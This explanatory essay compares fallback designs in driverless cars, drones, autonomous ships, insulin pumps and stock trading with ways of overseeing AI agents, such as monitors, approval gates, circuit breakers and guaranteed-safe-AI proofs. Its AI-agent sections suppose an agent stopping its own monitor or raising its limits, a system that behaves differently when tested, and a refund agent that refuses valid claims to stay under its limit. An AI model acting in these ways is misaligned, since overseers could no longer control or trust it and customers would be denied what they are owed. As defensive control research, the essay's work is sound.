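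Waymo's reduction in crashes varies widely by city. Its crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

A fleet's average crash rate can fail to show danger in rare situations. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and one mile in 100,000 passes through a construction closure. If those miles were 1,000 times as dangerous as the rest, they would raise the fleet's crash rate by only 1%. That increase would be hard to notice in the statistics, but people working in the closure would face a much greater danger.

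Waymo's claim about its average and the California DMV's claim about closures can therefore both be right. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reported that the DMV based its order on "recurring incursions" into places with workers and equipment. Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. But even eleven entries without a collision would rule out only a collision rate above about 24% per entry, at 95% confidence.

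Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so earlier versions drove many of the recorded miles. Freeway miles are probably a small part of the record, because Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California only in November 2025 and paused them six months later.

Counting encounters with closures would give better evidence than counting miles. To show that its cars enter fewer than 1 closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in which no car entered one. A test fleet that met 20 closures a day could reach that number in 150 days if the software stayed the same. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can stop a car from entering a closure and record that the software would have entered it.

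### Keeping a safety case true

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires the developer of an autonomous product to produce a safety case. The developer defines "acceptably safe", breaks this down into smaller claims and supplies evidence for each. An independent assessor checks the result. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes to consider, but it does not set a driving test or a maximum crash rate.

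The standard also allows road experience to disprove the safety case. Developers choose *safety performance indicators*, measurements that would show whether a claim is false, and monitor them after launch. For a claim that cars avoid closed lanes, a sensible indicator is the number of entries per 1,000 closures. Each entry counts against the claim, even if nobody is hurt. If the 13 entries in April and May had all ended harmlessly, a developer who monitored only crashes would have had no warning from them.

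### When an aircraft loses its pilot's signal

An uncrewed aircraft has *lost link* when its remote pilot can no longer control it by radio. Because the pilot cannot send instructions at that point, operators have to load a *lost-link procedure* before the flight. A typical one has several steps:

1. The aircraft waits a set time in case the signal returns.
2. It sends a warning code through its transponder, the radio device that identifies it to air traffic control. In the United States the code is 7400.
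3. It flies a planned route to a holding area and circles there.
4. If the link is still missing after a set time, it lands at a chosen site. As a last resort, some aircraft can end the flight by coming down in an empty area.

Air traffic controllers need to know an aircraft's plan in advance so they can keep other aircraft away. Predictability may therefore matter more than finding the best route. A program that chose a new destination in flight could make the controllers' job harder.

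Small drones often fly home or land where they are, and the right choice depends on the battery and the wind. A drone 5 kilometres away that flies at 15 metres per second gets home in under 6 minutes in still air. Against a wind of 10 metres per second, the trip takes almost 17 minutes. With 15 minutes of charge left, the drone would come down short of home, so the procedure has to send it to a nearer landing site while one is still in range.

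The procedure is itself software and can fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link, and a software fault kept it from turning back as planned. It flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control from another ground station.

### Fallback at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. The code, in IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111th Session*, is built around an *operational envelope*, which describes what the whole ship can do and in what conditions.

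| Condition | Meaning in the code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | It follows its route in clear weather |
| Degraded state | Something has gone wrong, but the ship can still operate within its envelope | A camera fails, but the radar works |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a state that its designers defined in advance | It loses contact with shore in fog and holds its position |
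| Contingency plan | The fallback state is no longer enough | Its engine fails, so it drops anchor and calls for tugs |

For the IMO, fallback involves more than stopping the ship. Designers must plan how the ship enters a fallback state, stays there safely and eventually recovers. The planned response must be testable, and a risk assessment may show that the ship needs several independent fallback states. Electrical power must last through the fallback, and the anchor must work remotely or automatically. Loss of the connection to shore, or a security breach at the control centre, can also trigger a fallback.

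A human master remains responsible for the ship, from shore if nobody is aboard. The IMO also wants operators to be ready to take over at all times, with "ample time" to understand the situation. That is realistic on the open sea. A ship that loses power 5 kilometres from a coast and drifts towards it at 1 metre per second has more than 80 minutes before it reaches land.

In a harbour, there may be almost no time for a person to take over a ship. IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship to travel up to 15 times its own length while stopping with its engine in reverse, which is 4.5 kilometres for a 300-metre ship. In March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power about four minutes before it hit a bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. The crew and local pilots aboard dropped an anchor but could not stop the ship.

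The code is voluntary and has applied since 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), IMO plans to gather experience with the code first, starting with a meeting in December 2026 to work on a framework for doing so. It expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032.

### Insulin that nobody can take back

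In an automated insulin delivery system for people with diabetes, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. Too little for several hours can let dangerous acids build up in the blood, so the pump can't safely stay off for long.

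The pump can stop in a second, but the insulin already in the body keeps working for hours. A controller therefore has to limit each dose before giving it. Let *G* be the measured glucose in milligrams per decilitre, *e* the largest sensor error, *S* the drop that one unit of insulin causes, and *I* the insulin that has still to act. To keep glucose from falling below 70, a common threshold for "low", the controller needs

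*I* ≤ (*G* − *e* − 70)/*S*.

This is the same kind of rule as the docking craft's speed limit. Insulin that has been delivered but has not yet acted is like speed, because its effect continues after the controller detects a mistake.

Suppose *S* is 50, and the sensor measures 200 when the true value is 140. A controller aiming for 110 would give 1.8 units, and glucose would fall to 50. If the designers had allowed for an error of 60, the limit would be 1.4 units and glucose would fall only to 70. Glucose could fall much further if the controller ignored insulin that had not yet taken effect, because five minutes later the reading would still be high and the controller would order another dose.

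The example leaves out food, exercise and the glucose the liver releases, all of which real devices must allow for. If the sensor fails, a device can return to a preset background dose and sound an alarm. If the alarm wakes someone, the wearer can then eat sugar, which works in minutes.

### Which cases resemble a crewed spacecraft

A car on a quiet street can reach safety most easily because it can stop within seconds, wait for hours and rely on someone to collect it. A ship on the open sea also has time, as does a robotic spacecraft in safe mode.

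An uncrewed aircraft is closer to a crewed lander because its backup must keep flying all the way to the ground. But it can usually circle first, and its designers can sacrifice it to protect people below, which a lander's designers cannot do because the people they must protect are aboard. Insulin delivery is like spacecraft control in another way, since some commands cannot be undone. A spacecraft can counter a thruster firing with an opposite one if there is time and fuel, but a pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered.

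A vehicle can lose its easy escape within minutes, as when a ship leaves the open sea for a narrow channel. Regulators can restrict where the software operates, as California did when it kept Waymo off freeways but left it on city streets. A port can require tugs to accompany a ship past a bridge. A lunar lander cannot avoid its most dangerous stretch, the last few metres above the ground, so its engineers need good evidence about the software before the descent begins.

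## Overseeing AI agents that act faster than people can

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing code, running other software or sending an email, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. It can take hundreds of actions before a person has read the first, so human supervision alone is often too slow, a problem that automated stock trading had years before language models did.

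### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In July 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. A technician missed the eighth. When trading opened on 1 August, the signal meant to activate the new code instead activated a disused program on that server. The program no longer kept track of completed trades, so it went on sending orders that customers had never placed.

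The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of some stocks it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

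An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The system kept trading while engineers looked for the fault. At one point the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old program on those servers too.

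The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate they would pass a $2 million limit in less than a second, so a person watching a screen could not enforce it.

### Pre-set limits and circuit breakers

A 2010 SEC rule requires brokers to automatically block orders that would take the firm past a pre-set financial limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Knight Capital agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had violated the rule. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

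Let *P* be the value of the positions a firm already has, *O* the value of orders it has sent but the exchange has not yet completed, *n* the value of a new order and *L* the limit. The firm should send the order only if

*P* + *O* + *n* ≤ *L*.

Suppose the limit is $2 million and the firm has positions worth $1.5 million and uncompleted orders (*O*) worth $0.4 million. A new order for $0.2 million would take the total to $2.1 million, so the software should reject it. If the software left out *O*, it would calculate a total of $1.7 million and accept the order. Knight's position limits left out *O*. Uncompleted orders have yet to take effect, like insulin that a pump has delivered but the body has not yet used.

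A limit on each order would not have been enough, since Knight's average trade was only about 100 shares. The total needs a limit too. Another useful control, which Knight's router lacked, compares what enters a program with what leaves it. If a customer orders 1,000 shares, the router should never buy more than 1,000 on that customer's behalf.

A firm that checks its positions only after trading can exceed its limit by as much as those positions grow before the check. At the average rate Knight's positions grew, a ten-second delay would have let them go about $25 million over the limit.

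A *circuit breaker* stops activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. American exchanges pause all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They pause it again at 13% and end the day's trading at 20%, although the first two pauses do not apply near the end of the day. The pause gives people time to find out what is happening.

A circuit breaker based on an index is a poor defence against one firm's mistake. Knight accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, but it was buying some stocks and selling others, so the effects on an index would partly cancel out. A pause also doesn't reverse earlier trades, so Knight would still have had to get rid of the positions it had already built up.

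### Five conditions for borrowing from spaceflight

Knight's router followed written rules, while an AI agent can choose actions that nobody anticipated. Runtime assurance is designed for controllers like that, and it would work for an AI agent if five conditions held:

1. Software can measure the harm.
2. The system can always reach a safe state.
3. The monitor and backup do not depend on the agent.
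4. The agent cannot alter them.
5. The limits cover every harm that matters.

Two hypothetical agents show how demanding these conditions are. One updates a shop's customer database, and the other answers customers' emails and pays refunds.

The simplex architecture is difficult to apply to language model agents mainly because their surroundings are hard to describe. A few numbers describe a docking craft's state, but nobody has a comparable description of a shop and its customers. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) argues that the architecture is difficult to apply because language models fail through faulty reasoning and missed procedures, not broken hardware or explicit logic errors. That alone is not an obstacle, since the safety proof does not depend on why the primary controller fails.

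### Rules that software can check

Software can measure much of the possible damage to the database. It can check that every order belongs to an existing customer and that the agent deletes no more than 100 records an hour, and it can add up the refunds. But it cannot easily detect whether an email is misleading, because that depends on what the words mean and what the customer already knows.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tests rules that consist of an event, a condition and a response. For example, before an agent transfers money, a rule can require the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member.

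On a benchmark of risky programming tasks, the rules detected over 90% of the unsafe code that the agent tried to run. On a benchmark for household robots, they stopped every hazardous task, including pouring water on a laptop. The robot agent's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, so speed was not a problem.

Wang and colleagues based their rules on the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so these results show how well rules work when the people writing them know the dangers in advance. Some rules pause the agent until a person decides, which takes much longer than a few milliseconds. When a language model wrote the rules for the programming tasks, they caught 87% of risky code in new cases, but some protected only the sensitive files given as examples. A model-written rule for the robot banned all pouring, which would have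 stopped the robot from watering a plant.

Translating a policy into exact rules is a common difficulty, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, concluded that it is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A guardrail that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule gives false confidence. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study, uses "certified" to mean that a guardrail is reliable relative to fixed tests or stated statistical assumptions, not that it guarantees safety in general.

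### Undoing what an agent has done

A database can group several changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect completely or not at all. The agent makes its changes, the monitor inspects them, and the database either commits them (makes them permanent) or rolls them back. This is easier than controlling a spacecraft because the monitor can examine the actual result and discard it, instead of having to predict what a command will do.

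Rolling back changes works only until other people or programs act on them. If a shop's agent commits a wrong address and the warehouse sends a parcel there, restoring the old address will not bring the parcel back. So the shop should check the agent's changes before committing them. It also needs a deadline for the check, because an open transaction may prevent other programs from changing the same records.

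Emails and payments can't be reliably rolled back. Stopping the refund agent prevents further damage, but a customer may already have spent the money. The shop can gain some time by holding every email and refund for ten minutes before sending it. It could also hold a refund until the warehouse has recorded the returned goods. *What Can Be Enforced?* notes that monitors that can hold actions and release them later can enforce more policies than monitors that can only stop a program.

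*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a *safe halt* when information is missing or contradictory. The agent takes no action, briefly explains the problem and passes it to a person. The paper also recommends narrow permissions, so that an agent can read measurements freely but take physical actions only if they are reversible and limited in size. A safe halt suits an agent that handles refunds, because most customers can wait a day, but an agent balancing a power grid would need a backup that could keep the grid running.

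### When one model checks another copy of itself

The refund monitor needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If it adds up refunds from the agent's notes, it will miss any that the agent failed to write down, so it should use the bank's records. It should also reach its decisions differently from the agent, or the two may make the same mistakes.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents on simulated airline and retail tasks. In one design, a checker that knew the company's policy reviewed each action before it took effect and sent rejected actions back for revision. The checker intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks correctly without breaking the policy. After an intervention, they completed the task at most 21% of the time. The designs with checkers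 also made the models process two to nearly three times as much text.

Two features of the experiment help explain this. The same language model planned, acted and checked, so the checker probably shared many of the agent's misunderstandings. The system also carried out the third proposal if the checker rejected three in a row. Sah and colleagues did this to keep the tasks moving, and counted any resulting violation. A simplex system would instead have switched to a trusted backup, perhaps by passing the customer to a person. Both models were also small, so stronger agents may recover from a rejection more often.

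Blocking actions does not always reduce success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks, which always give the same answer in the same situation, made agents safer and more successful on another set of tasks. The checks blocked actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. This result should encourage the owner of the database agent, but the evidence is still limited. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty grade because each depends on one or two studies in narrow areas.

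### An agent that can reach its own monitor

A docking controller outputs only thrust commands, which cannot change the speed limit that the monitor enforces or switch off the monitor's computer. Engineers still have to keep a faulty controller from overwriting the monitor's memory, but this would happen only by accident, and none of the controller's ordinary commands would cause it.

An agent that can run commands on a computer has many possible outputs. If its monitor is a program on the same computer, the agent could issue a command that stops the monitor or raises its limits. The safety proof must then treat the monitor as part of the system's state. Engineers must show that no command the monitor accepts could lead to a change in the monitor, its limits or its backup.

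The shop can do much of this with permissions. The bank can enforce the refund limit under an account the agent cannot use. The database agent's login can let it edit customer records but not permissions, logs or backups. The problem is harder for an agent that maintains the shop's software, because its normal work may include the login system the monitor depends on. The shop could run the monitor on a separate computer and have different people approve changes to it.

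An agent can disable a safeguard without intending any harm. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the function that controlled when the old program stopped, and nobody retested the program. An agent tidying up code could make the same mistake much faster.

A low failure rate in random tests is also weak evidence that a monitor will work on a capable agent. Suppose the monitor has a gap that lets through one random command in a million. A thruster controller might never produce that command, but an agent that plans ahead might find it on the first day because it happens to be the quickest way to finish a task. Permissions that rule out a whole class of commands protect better, provided they work as intended.

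### Harms outside the limits

The database agent could obey every rule and still enter 50 plausible but wrong addresses a day. The refund agent could stay below its spending limit by refusing every valid claim. Like the docking craft that approaches too slowly, it would never trigger the monitor.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of enforcement is adequate, because designers cannot list all the ways an agent might fail. The argument is weaker for refunds, because a limit of $5,000 a day works whatever made the agent overspend. The designer has to list the harms but not their causes. The argument is strong for emails, because the harms are also hard to list. An email could insult a customer, reveal a secret or promise something illegal, and rules against these would not cover every other harm.

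### Approval gates and authority limits

In its software handbook, NASA defines an agentic system as AI that plans, uses tools and acts autonomously "within defined authority". It recommends that projects document the limits of that authority and decide who will handle situations outside them. It also recommends *approval gates*, points at which an agent must wait for permission to act. For AI systems in general, it advises monitoring during operation and circuit breakers that respond to safety violations.

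An approval gate gives a person time by holding an action until someone approves it, but this adds delay and labour. If the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, the shop needs more than eight reviewers. If only refunds above $200 need approval, and 2% of refunds are that large, one person can review them in ten minutes an hour.

The other 980 refunds could still add up to $196,000 an hour, so the shop also needs a circuit breaker, which might stop all refunds once they total $20,000 in an hour. If the shop runs ten agents, the limit has to apply to their combined total. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking automatic limits that covered the whole firm.

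Reviewers also need independent information, such as the order and payment records. If they see only the agent's summary of a claim, they have to trust it, much as astronauts must trust a display when shadows hide the ground.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. They argue that testing is not enough, partly because it cannot easily rule out a system that recognises a test and behaves differently. Their approach has three parts:

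- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it will not.

In the docking example, the world model is the craft's equation of motion, the specification is that it must not hit the port too fast, and the verifier is the proof that it can always brake in time. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to much more complicated systems, including self-driving cars and data centres. AI could help write the models and proofs, which people or simple programs would check.

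They also want software to monitor whether the real world still matches the model, and a trusted backup to take over if it does not.

Model errors limit how long a guarantee lasts. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps ensures safety with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If an AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, the guaranteed chance of completing every step without an error is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

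### Objections to guaranteed safety

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. The tool that engineers used to verify the Perseverance Mars rover's landing software could guarantee that the software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly argues that the proposal only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model is accurate enough.

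*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it includes everything that might happen. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can support a proof without predicting the temperature. Engineers do the same when they allow for the largest possible error in a docking sensor. This is a good reply where engineers can establish such a bound, but nobody knows how to set a reliable and usefully narrow bound on a customer's reaction to an email.

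Dickson also expects any guarantees about physical behaviour to be approximate and to cover only short periods. But a short period can be enough if a backup could still recover the system afterwards, as in the simplex architecture. This works for an uncommitted database change but not for an email that has already been sent.

Another disagreement is about whether AI will make the work practical in time. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects the models and specifications to remain the main obstacle. The reply proposes AI assistants that draft models and look for cases the specification has missed, with people checking the results. AI has become much better at writing proofs since this exchange, but better proofs do not correct errors in the specification.

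*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but advises against it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, the shop could reasonably seek a proof that its database stays consistent and its refunds stay within a limit, but not a proof that its emails are harmless.
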